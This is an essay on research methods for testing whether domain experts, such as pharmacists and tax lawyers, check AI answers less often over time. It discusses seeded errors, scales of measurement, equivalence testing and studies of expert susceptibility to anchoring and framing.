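The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without the aid diagnosed it correctly. Among students who used the aid, those who noticed its error spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because the numbers didn't fit. Those who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. The two groups had spent similar amounts of time during the earlier blocks, so the speed of those checks could not have identified the inattentive students.

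In the second experiment, with 88 students, the simulation stopped as soon as they had accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, and they had to report what they had looked up and seen. Eleven accepted it, six of them without opening all the necessary readings. Of the five who had opened them all, only one could correctly report the readings that contradicted the diagnosis, and he could not clearly explain why he had accepted it anyway. Three others said a nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much too low. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

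Manzey and colleagues conclude that people can perform a check without taking in what they see. Lyell and colleagues drew on this idea of "looking but not seeing" in their study of prescribing. The recall test alone is not conclusive, because students took it after deciding. A student might have seen the low flow, dismissed it and later remembered it as normal because the accepted diagnosis implied a normal flow, much as some pilots misremembered the false fire alert. The reading times in the first experiment are better evidence of inattention, since they don't depend on memory.

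In the crossed design, a third possibility is that a tax lawyer might open the right database entry, read it attentively and not understand that it contradicts the AI. This was unlikely for the well-trained students but may be common among novices in another field. To identify these cases, the researcher can add a final session in which everyone has to check similar answers fully and earns money for each error they find. If someone finds a type of error they missed earlier, they probably weren't paying attention the first time, whereas if they miss it again, they probably lack the knowledge. The researcher can also use this session to measure how long each person's checks take and how often they succeed, which are the *c* and *d* of the decision rule.

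Reading times are also hard to compare between groups, because experts read material in their field faster than novices do. A pharmacist may be able to check an entry thoroughly in five seconds, while a lawyer could only glance at it. It is better to compare each person's own reading times and see whether they slow down when the entry contradicts the answer.

### Where to put the seeded errors

Seeded errors show whether people's checks work, but too many of them teach participants to be suspicious and check more than they otherwise would. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* put errors in half of one group's cases. This design measures the harm from wrong advice efficiently, but it can't show how people respond to an AI that is nearly always right.

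A single early error can change how much people check. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, two groups worked with the aid for two hours, and it gave 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. One group had also received a wrong diagnosis at the very start. That group opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92.0% in the other group, and the difference lasted for the whole session. Their trust in the aid fell sharply and then slowly recovered, but they did not check less as it recovered. Across these groups and two others that worked for only half an hour, two of the 44 students who had seen an early error accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

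A researcher who scatters errors through a study to track a decline in checking may therefore keep interrupting that decline. The effect will also be stronger for experts. Suppose the study includes five errors. If experts notice 90% of them and novices 40%, as in the earlier example, experts receive an average of 4.5 reminders and novices receive two. Experts' checking might then decline more slowly even if each reminder and each right answer affected both groups equally. This would be a real benefit of expertise, but its size would depend on how many errors the researcher included.

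To avoid this, the researcher can make every answer right until the last session and measure the decline in checking by what people look up. Manzey and colleagues did something similar. They also told everyone that the experiment would last five blocks, although it stopped after one or four, so that nobody would expect a test at the end.

In the crossed design, both errors should come in the last week, one in each field. If each field had its own three weeks with an error at the end, people who noticed the first error would start the second field on their guard. This is one reason to alternate between the fields every week. The first error will still affect how people treat the second, so half of the participants should get the tax error first and half the drug error.

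With so few errors, however, the study would provide little data on how often people accept them. Suppose 10% of people accept the error in their own field and 20% accept the one in the other field. A study with two separate groups would need about 200 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing the same people in both fields may reduce the number somewhat, but 120 people would probably still be too few. They would read 28,800 answers in total (240 each), all of which could be used to estimate their slopes, but only 240 of those answers would contain errors.

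Researchers can test whether detection declines, without showing anyone a second error, by giving different people their first error at different times. Among students who had not yet seen an error, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 accepted it after 20. These results gave no sign that a longer run of correct answers made people worse at catching the error, but the groups were very small. The acceptance rate was about 14 percentage points lower after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, with a rough 95% interval from 37 points lower to 10 points higher, so a modest decline in detection is still possible.

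The type of error also matters. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave some participants practice with an aid that sometimes failed to raise an alarm. These participants became more careful about missed alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly or make fewer commission errors. A study that seeds only false statements could therefore miss a decline in how hard people look for what the AI left out. The errors in the two fields also need to be equally hard to find. Other tax lawyers and pharmacists could check the answers beforehand, and the study could keep only the errors that about nine in ten of them find in their own field.

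If the AI makes no errors for six weeks, participants get no reminders that it can be wrong, so this design can't measure the effect of those reminders. To measure it, the researcher could randomly assign half of the participants to a version in which, say, one answer in 20 is wrong throughout. If expertise slows the decline in checking only in that version, the protection depends on the AI making enough errors for experts to notice.

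### Four ways to describe the same decline

Suppose novices' checking falls from 60% to 30% of answers, while experts' falls from 90% to 72%. It seems obvious that the novices declined more, but this depends on the scale:

| Measure | Novices | Experts | Larger decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in percentage points | 30 | 18 | Novices |
| Share of initial checks lost | 50% | 20% | Novices |
| Fall in log odds | 1.25 | 1.25 | Neither |
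| Growth in unchecked answers | 1.75 times | 2.8 times | Experts |

The odds of checking are the chance that a person checks divided by the chance that they don't. When the novices' checking rate falls from 60% to 30%, their odds fall from 1.5 (60 to 40) to about 0.43 (30 to 70). The experts' odds fall from 9 to about 2.57. Both groups' odds fall by a factor of 3.5, which has a natural logarithm of about 1.25.

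All four descriptions are correct. The log-odds scale is useful for asking whether the same influence has acted on both groups. In a simple model, everyone has some inclination to check, which varies from answer to answer, and they check when it is strong enough. If a run of right answers weakens that inclination by the same amount in everyone, people who used to check about half the time will change their behaviour most, because many of their decisions were close. People who nearly always checked will change less, because their inclination was usually much stronger than it needed to be. With suitable assumptions about how the inclination varies, the same weakening lowers everyone's log odds of checking by the same amount. The invented experts started with a higher rate of checking, but on this scale they have no special resistance to a run of right answers.

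Harm depends on how many wrong answers get through, so log odds are the wrong scale for measuring it and percentage points are only roughly right. If experts' checks find 90% of errors and novices' find 40%, then out of every 100 wrong answers, the number that get past novices rises from 76 to 88, and the number that get past experts rises from 19 to about 35. Experts still let through far fewer errors, but their decline in checking adds about 16, compared with 12 for novices, because each check an expert drops was more likely to catch an error.

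Researchers should publish their choice of scale, and the question that justifies it, before seeing the results. Otherwise they can pick whichever scale supports their view. A researcher studying whether experts respond differently to a run of right answers would usually choose log odds, while one advising a hospital would choose errors that get through. Reporting both would let readers see whether the conclusion depends on the scale.

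The choice of scale doesn't always affect which group has declined more. If both groups start at a checking rate of 80% and novices fall to 40% while experts fall to 60%, the novices have fallen further on any scale that keeps higher rates above lower ones, because their fall includes all of the experts' fall. The scale matters when the groups cover different ranges, as in the table. It is therefore worth trying to start both groups at the same level, for example by making checks easier for novices.

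The researcher shouldn't match the groups by selecting experts and novices who started with the same checking rate. Suppose everyone selected checked 80% of answers in the first week, which is low for experts and high for novices. Some of them were just having an unusual week, so in later weeks the experts' average will tend to rise and the novices' average will tend to fall. This effect, called regression to the mean, would make novices seem to decline faster even if nobody's habits had changed.

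### Floors and ceilings

A decline is hard to see in checking rates that start near zero or 100%. Someone who checks 5% of answers can't fall by more than 5 points, which is called a floor effect. Someone who checks 99% would fall only to 96.6% if their log odds fell by 1.25, as in the example above. With 20 answers a week, that is a drop of about half an answer a week, which a short study would probably miss. This is a ceiling effect, and it tends to make experts look immune because they are the most likely to start near 100%.

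Checking rates in the space-capsule experiments were close to the ceiling. The researchers had told all the students that the aid was imperfect and warned them to check its diagnoses, so even those who had never met an error opened 92.0% of the necessary readings. The gap between them and the students who had met one was only 5.4 points, but in log odds it is about 1.2 (a rough conversion, since it uses group averages), nearly as large as the declines in the table. The steady rate of necessary checks in these experiments is therefore weaker evidence against verification decay than it looks.

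A small pilot study would show whether either group's checking rate starts too high or too low. If experts check everything, the researcher can make checks slower or give people a second task to do at the same time. If novices check nothing, the researcher can raise the stakes or make checks easier. Scoring the completeness of each check also helps, because a pharmacist who opens the database for every answer may still read less and less of each entry. The log-odds scale can't solve the problem by itself. It stretches out differences near the ends, but it can't reveal a decline if a person checks all 20 answers every week.

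### A slope for each person

The simplest analysis pools all the answers in each group and draws a line through the weekly averages. This ignores the fact that 240 decisions by one person are much more alike than single decisions by 240 people, so it makes the result look far more certain than it is. A mixed model avoids this by estimating a starting level and a slope for each person while also estimating how these vary across people. For each answer in the crossed design,

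log odds of checking = *a* + *b* × *t* + *w*

where *t* is the number of weeks since the start, and *a* and *b* are that person's own starting level and slope in that field. The term *w* belongs to the question, since some answers look more doubtful than others to everybody. The model then describes what the slopes depend on:

*b* = *β* + profession + field + *δ* × own field + *v*

*β* is a baseline slope, and the terms for profession and field account for general differences between lawyers and pharmacists and between tax and drugs. "Own field" is 1 when people read about their own subject and 0 otherwise, so *δ* is the effect of expertise on the slope. A positive *δ* means that checking declines more slowly where people are experts. The last term, *v*, is the remaining variation specific to each person in each field. A similar equation describes the starting levels, so that a high level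 of checking is not confused with a slow decline.

Individual slopes also show how a decline in checking is spread across people, which an average does not. An average fall from 80% to 60% could mean that everyone checks somewhat less, or that a quarter of people have stopped checking while the rest check as often as before. In the second case, an employer would need to find the people who had stopped, and reminding everyone else would achieve little.

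But the model gives poor estimates for people who always or never check, who were common in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Someone who checks every answer for six weeks provides hardly any information about their slope in log odds. The model then estimates that slope mostly from other participants' data, and may give that person a decline that doesn't appear in their own. If more people always check in their own field than in the other field, this could distort the comparison between experts and novices.

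The researcher should separately count participants who stop checking altogether and report how many there are in each field. If there are many, it makes more sense to measure what share have stopped by each week in each field, and then how much the others have cut back, because expertise could affect one and not the other. For instance, a pharmacist's knowledge might keep them from ever giving up on checking drug answers, but not from checking fewer of them each week.

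## What zero decay in experts would show

Suppose the study of tax lawyers and pharmacists finds that people's checking stays level in their own field and falls by 8 points a week in the other. It would be natural to conclude that checking declines only in people who don't know the subject, so the decline is not a general effect of using AI. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Experts' checking did not fall.
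2. Novices' checking did fall.
3. The tasks were matched.
4. The study measured real checking.
5. People used the AI for long enough for a decline to appear.
6. Therefore, the decline depends on lacking domain knowledge and is not a general effect of using AI.

A study could produce these same results even if any of the five premises were false, and the conclusion would still be too strong if all of them were true.

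### Showing that checking did not fall

A researcher may report that experts show no decline in checking when the study was too small to rule out a large one. Suppose checking among 12 pharmacists falls by an average of 6 percentage points, and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 7. Because the interval includes zero, the decline is not statistically significant, but the data are also consistent with a fall of as much as 19 points.

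Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found that psychologists often make this mistake. The words "no effect" appeared in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result. Lakens points out that no statistical test can support the claim that an effect is exactly zero. But a test can rule out effects large enough to matter. This method, called equivalence testing, comes from drug research, where scientists may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

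The researcher first chooses a margin, say 10 points, and then runs two one-sided tests. One asks whether the data would be surprising if checking had really fallen by 10 points or more, and the other asks the same about a rise of 10 points or more. If both answers are yes, the researcher can conclude that the true change is smaller than 10 points. An equivalent method is to see whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −10 and +10. (It is 90% because each test allows a 5% risk of error at its own end.)

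A study can have four outcomes, which these invented results illustrate. The standard deviation is 20 points in each.

| Experts tested | Average change | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −6 | −16 to +4 | Undetermined |
| 35 | −1 | −7 to +5 | Close enough to zero |
| 100 | −12 | −15 to −9 | A fall, possibly larger than the margin |
| 400 | −3 | −5 to −1 | A real fall, but smaller than the margin |

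Only the results for 35 and 400 experts would count as zero decay. The result for 400 experts would also be a statistically significant decline, so it could accurately be reported as either zero decay or a decline.

To plan such a study, one divides the margin by the standard deviation, which here gives 0.5. For an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence, the approximate number of experts is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.5² ≈ 34

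and Lakens's exact calculation gives 35. Halving the margin to 5 points would roughly quadruple the number, to about 137. The calculation also assumes that the true change is exactly zero. If experts' checking really fell by 3 points, which is well inside the margin, a study of 35 people would have only about a 64% chance of showing that the fall was smaller than 10.

The standard deviation has to be that of individual changes in checking rate, which can differ a lot from the standard deviation of the rates themselves. Suppose checking rates have a standard deviation of 20 points in both the first and last weeks. If people mostly keep their places relative to one another (a correlation of .8 between the weeks), their changes have a standard deviation of about 13 points, and 15 or so experts are enough. If the correlation is only .2, the changes have a standard deviation of about 25 points,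 and the study needs about 55 experts.

The choice of margin matters at least as much as the number of participants. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* (Lakens, Scheel and Isager, 2018) explains several ways to choose the smallest effect worth caring about. For checking AI output, the obvious way is to start from the harm that missed errors would cause. If experts' checks find 90% of errors, a 10-percentage-point fall in the share of answers they check lets through nine more of every 100 wrong answers. A hospital might tolerate that for questions about vitamin tablets but not warfarin.

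When researchers have no such basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that their study has enough people to detect. This is practical, but it gives small studies wide margins. With nine experts and the same standard deviation, the margin would be about 20 points, so a researcher could report zero decay even if nearly a fifth of all checks had disappeared.

An unchanged figure can establish little, as in the aneurysm study, which compared the same radiologists with and without AI software. The neuroradiologists confidently cleared harmless places in 19 of 30 readings under both conditions, which Kim and colleagues describe as resilience to automation bias. But a simple 95% interval on the difference extends about 24 percentage points either way. That rules out a drop as large as the residents' (40 points) but not one as large as the moderately experienced radiologists'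 (13 points). The interval also treats the 30 readings as independent, although they came from three people.

### Four more ways to be wrong

Level checking among experts is evidence that expertise protects them only if novices' checking fell by more. Suppose that novices' checking fell by 10 points (95% interval 2 to 18) and experts' by 5 (95% interval from a fall of 13 to a rise of 3). The decline is significant in novices and not in experts, but the difference between the groups is only 5 points, with an interval from −6 to 16, which is hardly any evidence that they differ. The researcher has to test the difference itself, which *δ* measures in the model of individual slopes. An equivalence test on the experts alone doesn't solve the problem. If it shows that their checking changed by less than 10 points, and novices' fell by 12, the two declines may still be nearly the same.

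The tasks may also be less well matched than they seem. Even if everyone has the same database, it may list medicines only by their generic names and describe interactions in technical language. Laypeople may then give up because they can't use it, even if they are willing to check. Medical librarians would make a useful third group, because they know how to search such databases but know much less pharmacology than pharmacists. If the librarians' checking also stayed level, the novices' decline would seem to come from the difficulty of looking things up rather than from a lack of domain knowledge.

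Strict workplace procedures can make the measure of checking unreliable. If a pharmacy requires its staff to open the interaction entry before they close a customer's query, the log will show 100% checking even if the staff stopped reading the entries in the second week. A log can also miss a decline in how often people check answers against their own memory. Seeded errors at the end of the study would help expose both problems if enough people received them.

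It is harder to decide how long people need to use the AI. The expert who would have stopped after 40 clean checks showed no decline in 30 tasks, and nobody knows in advance how many clean checks a real expert would do before stopping. A reasonable minimum is several times as long as novices take to decline, but even that could be too short, because the expert in that example kept checking for 20 times as long as the novice.

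All five premises have to hold at once. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%. So a single study that finds no decline in experts' checking should persuade people less than they might expect from judging each premise separately.

### Three explanations of a level line

Even if all the premises are true, experts' confidence or professional pride, rather than their knowledge, could explain why their checking didn't decline. To test the effect of knowledge, researchers could randomly assign half the novices to a pharmacology course before the study and the other half to an equally long course in something irrelevant. If checking then declined more slowly in the pharmacology group, knowledge would be at least part of the cause. Finding no difference would be much weaker evidence against knowledge, because a few weeks of teaching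 can't produce an expert.

Zero decay in experts would also not be enough to show that the decline in checking isn't a general effect of using AI. Coffee keeps most people awake, but some regular drinkers sleep soundly after it. Caffeine may no longer affect them, or it may affect them less than it affects other people. Or it may affect them as much as anyone, but they are so tired that they fall asleep anyway.

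If experts keep checking at the same rate through a run of correct AI answers, there are three possible explanations. The run may not reduce checking at all in people who know the subject. Expertise may weaken the effect without removing it. Or the same process may be operating at full strength in experts, but something hides it or delays its consequences. Only the first explanation would mean that the decline is confined to novices, and even then only on the tasks the study used.

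To tell a boundary from a weakened effect, the researcher can make a decline more likely, for instance by giving people a second task or running the study longer. A weak effect should eventually become visible. Including people with intermediate expertise, such as first-year pharmacy students, final-year students and newly qualified pharmacists, would also help. If the decline shrinks steadily as expertise increases, expertise probably weakens it, whereas a sudden disappearance suggests a boundary. No study can settle this completely, because a very weak effect will always fit inside the margin.

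If experts' checking shows no decay, the process may not occur in experts, which would be a boundary, or something may be hiding it. To find out which, the researcher could lift the rule that makes staff open each entry, or withhold the errors that prompt experts to keep checking. The process might also be detectable before people check less often. Each week, participants could estimate how many of the AI's next 100 answers will be right, and earn more for accurate estimates. If experts' estimates rise as fast as novices' and experts spend less and less time on each database entry, the process is probably under way in them too. If neither changes, a boundary becomes more plausible.

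Telling a weakened effect from a hidden one also involves removing whatever hides it and then comparing how fast checking falls in each group. If experts' checking now falls as fast as novices', the effect was at full strength all along, whereas a slower fall means expertise does weaken it. A delayed effect can be identified only by observing experts for longer. Suppose novices' checking falls from 80% to 40% in four weeks and stays there. Experts who decline at a quarter of that speed will be at 70% after four weeks, and so will experts whose checking is going to settle at 70%. But after 16 weeks, the slow decliners will be at 40% and the others still at 70%.

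A hospital should respond differently to each explanation. If the decline in checking doesn't extend to experts, it can reasonably let them check AI output without much supervision, at least on similar tasks. If experts decline slowly, it needs to test them again after several months. If a rule is hiding the decline, it would be a serious mistake to conclude from the experts' steady results that they don't need the rule.

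### What each view predicts

A level line is only one possible result. The table compares what each view would lead one to expect if the study were sound:

| Experts' checking, compared with novices' | Expertise protects | Experts grow complacent too | Checking less is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays level | Clearest prediction | Hard to explain, unless experts had attention to spare | Expected if experts' checks are easy and errors are costly |
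| Falls more slowly | Also predicted | Compatible, since the declines need not be equal | Expected for the same reasons |
| Falls equally fast | Counts against protection from decline, though experts may still catch more errors | Clearest prediction | Expected if both groups have similar reasons to check |
| Falls faster | Contradicts the view | Possible if experts had more competing work | Expected if experts learn sooner that the AI is reliable, or began by checking too much |

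A slower decline in experts than in novices would probably be the most common result and the least useful, because it is consistent with all three views. No decline in experts, or a decline equal to that in novices, would better distinguish the protective view from the complacency view.

No result in the table would do much to test the view that checking less is reasonable. Suppose someone considers the three views equally likely, and thinks a level line had a 50% chance of occurring if expertise protects, 10% if experts grow complacent and 30% if people check as much as is worthwhile. (The figures are invented, and treating the views as strict alternatives is a simplification.) After seeing the level line, this person should give the views probabilities of 56%, 11% and 33%, which leaves the probability that checking less is reasonable unchanged.

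To test that view, the researcher could tell a random half of the participants halfway through the study that wrong decisions will now lose them five times as much money. People who had cut back on checking because it wasn't worthwhile should start checking more. If they don't, either they were checking less out of habit or they still believe that errors are too rare to matter. Their weekly estimates of the AI's reliability would help distinguish between these explanations.

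### Biases that experts turned out to share

Researchers have often found that experts are subject to other biases too. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked students and estate agents to tour a house and estimate its value. Both groups gave higher estimates when they had seen a higher listing price. This is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. A later study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, reports an anchoring index of 67% for estate agents, meaning that raising the listing price by $10,000 raised their estimates by about $6,700.

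However, expertise can change how an anchor works without removing its effect. According to *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, more precise prices influence amateurs more, but very precise ones can backfire with experts. An estate agent may be less swayed than an amateur by a house listed at €978,781.63. Earlier studies had tested experts only on things they knew how to price, so they could not show whether the difference came from knowledge of prices, general negotiating skill or both. A study that found zero decay in pharmacists would have the same problem if it tested them only on drugs.

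Physicians are susceptible to framing, in which equivalent descriptions lead to different choices. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues found that physicians, like patients and students, favored surgery for lung cancer more when they read how many patients survived it than when they read how many died.

Philosophers have argued about this kind of evidence in the most detail, because it threatens one of their methods. They often test a moral theory against their intuitions about imaginary cases. Psychologists and experimental philosophers found that laypeople's intuitions about such cases shift with irrelevant details, such as the order in which the cases appear. The usual reply, the "expertise defence", is that professional philosophers are experts, so evidence about laypeople does not automatically apply to them. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann describe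 this as an analogy with law and mathematics. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that the defence needs philosophers' intuitions to be both different from laypeople's and better, meaning less subject to irrelevant influences.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested the defence with pairs of moral dilemmas. In one pair, a runaway boxcar will kill five people. Someone can save them by pushing a hiker in front of it in one version, or by flipping a switch that diverts it towards one person in the other. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reports that 54% of philosophers rated the two acts as morally equivalent when they read about the switch first, and 73% did when they read about it second. The figures for people with doctorates in ethics were 50% and 75%. Across the kinds of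 dilemma, order effects were about as large in philosophers as in non-philosophers.

*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015) tested two objections that defenders could still raise, that these philosophers had no settled opinion about the cases or that they had answered without thinking. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects whether they knew the problems, considered themselves experts on them and already had stable opinions. Half of the participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering and consider other ways of describing each case. The order effects were no smaller in philosophers who claimed familiarity, expertise or stable opinions, or in people who had to reflect.

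The study also tested framing. Participants read about a disaster that would kill several hundred people, and chose between saving some of them for certain and taking a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, but only 32% did when the options described how many would be saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

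This null result is much more informative than the one for neuroradiologists. The odds ratio for the effect of wording was 7.9 for philosophers and 6.4 for the other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's confidence interval implies that the philosophers' odds ratio was between about three quarters and twice that of the other academics. The study is therefore consistent with a little protection, but not with near immunity. The comparisons among philosophers are weaker because the groups were smaller, with only 99 ethics specialists in the analysis of order effects. These specialists showed larger effects than the other philosophers, but the difference was not significant (p = .06).

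Some defenders of expertise might reply that the participants weren't expert enough. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they are still inclined to think that order would not sway people with a high enough level of expertise, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem. They may be right, but a claim about a handful of people is very hard to test and has little bearing on the rest of the profession. Similarly, if pharmacists' checking of AI output declines, someone can always say that specialists in anticoagulants would have kept checking. To avoid this, researchers need to say who counts as an expert before they see the results.

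Another reply is that the supposed bias is reasonable. David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, it makes sense to prefer the certain option in the "saved" version and the gamble in the "die" version. This resembles Moray's objection to calling people complacent before working out how much they should check. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that experts on framing would presumably know the numbers were meant to be exact, and so should have shown a smaller effect. They also found that people's choices in the second scenario moved towards the ones they would have made under the opposite wording, which the at-least reading doesn't explain. But they don't rule out that some other interpretation could make the responses rational.

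Horvath and Wiegmann later tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. The overall effect was somewhat smaller in philosophers, but not significantly so. Framing affected both groups in the familiar choice between certain and uncertain rescues. In another scenario, a man on a pier could divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople were significantly more likely to agree that he should when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, while philosophers were not. Horvath and Wiegmann call this a genuine advantage, but, as with the comparison of novices and experts above, a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. They also didn't correct for testing five effects.

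The mixed results suggest that any defence of philosophers' expertise would have to be piecemeal. Philosophers might resist one irrelevant influence under certain conditions and be as susceptible as anyone to another, and nobody can tell which without testing them. This fits Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise. Zero decay in pharmacists' checking of AI output about drug interactions would therefore be poor evidence that they would keep checking AI-written summaries of clinical trials.

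Experts can even do worse than novices. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts were more likely than college students to show framing effects. But they also cite a broader meta-analysis that found no significant difference between types of participant.

These examples are a good reason not to assume that experts are immune to verification decay. They are much weaker evidence that experts' checking does decline, because anchoring and framing affect a single judgment, while decay develops over many. Philosophers are also an unusual test of expertise because they lack the rapid feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. A pharmacist can look up whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, but a philosopher seldom finds out whether an intuition about a runaway boxcar was correct.

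### Stating how far a result applies

If a study did find zero decay, people would probably summarise it as "experts are immune to AI complacency". Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, propose a way to discourage such summaries. They want every empirical paper in psychology to say which people, materials and procedures its findings should apply to, and why. The paper should also say whether the findings might depend on the time or culture in which the study took place. For the study of tax lawyers and pharmacists, the statement might read:

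We expect these results to apply to qualified tax lawyers and pharmacists who read short written answers in their own field and can check each one in a few minutes with a familiar reference work. The AI made no errors until the sixth week, and participants had no other work to do. We have no evidence about longer periods, busier conditions, an AI that makes regular errors, or output that takes hours to check. Most participants qualified before chatbots were common, and the results may differ for people who trained with chatbots.

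With a statement like this, other researchers know what would count as repeating the study. If someone later found that radiologists' checking declined during busy shifts, that would help show where the original result stops applying, without contradicting it. A decline in pharmacists' checking under the same conditions as the original study would put the result in doubt. Without the statement, the result's supporters could explain away any later decline by pointing to some difference between the studies.

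Researchers have an incentive to leave the limits of their claims vague, because journals and newspapers prefer broad claims. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay think that leaving other scientists to discover the limits has failed, since strong claims tend to survive long after later studies have shown them to be too broad. A researcher could also make a claim too narrow. Limiting it to the 120 people who took part would make it almost impossible to refute but of no use to a hospital. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay would let editors decide whether such a narrow claim is worth publishing.

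They do not expect researchers to list every condition that might matter, only those they know about or that other experts would consider important. For AI, one such condition is the version of the system. Developers may replace the chatbot before the study is published, and the new one may make errors less often, explain itself more persuasively or show its sources. Pharmacists who kept checking the old version for six weeks might not do the same with the new one.
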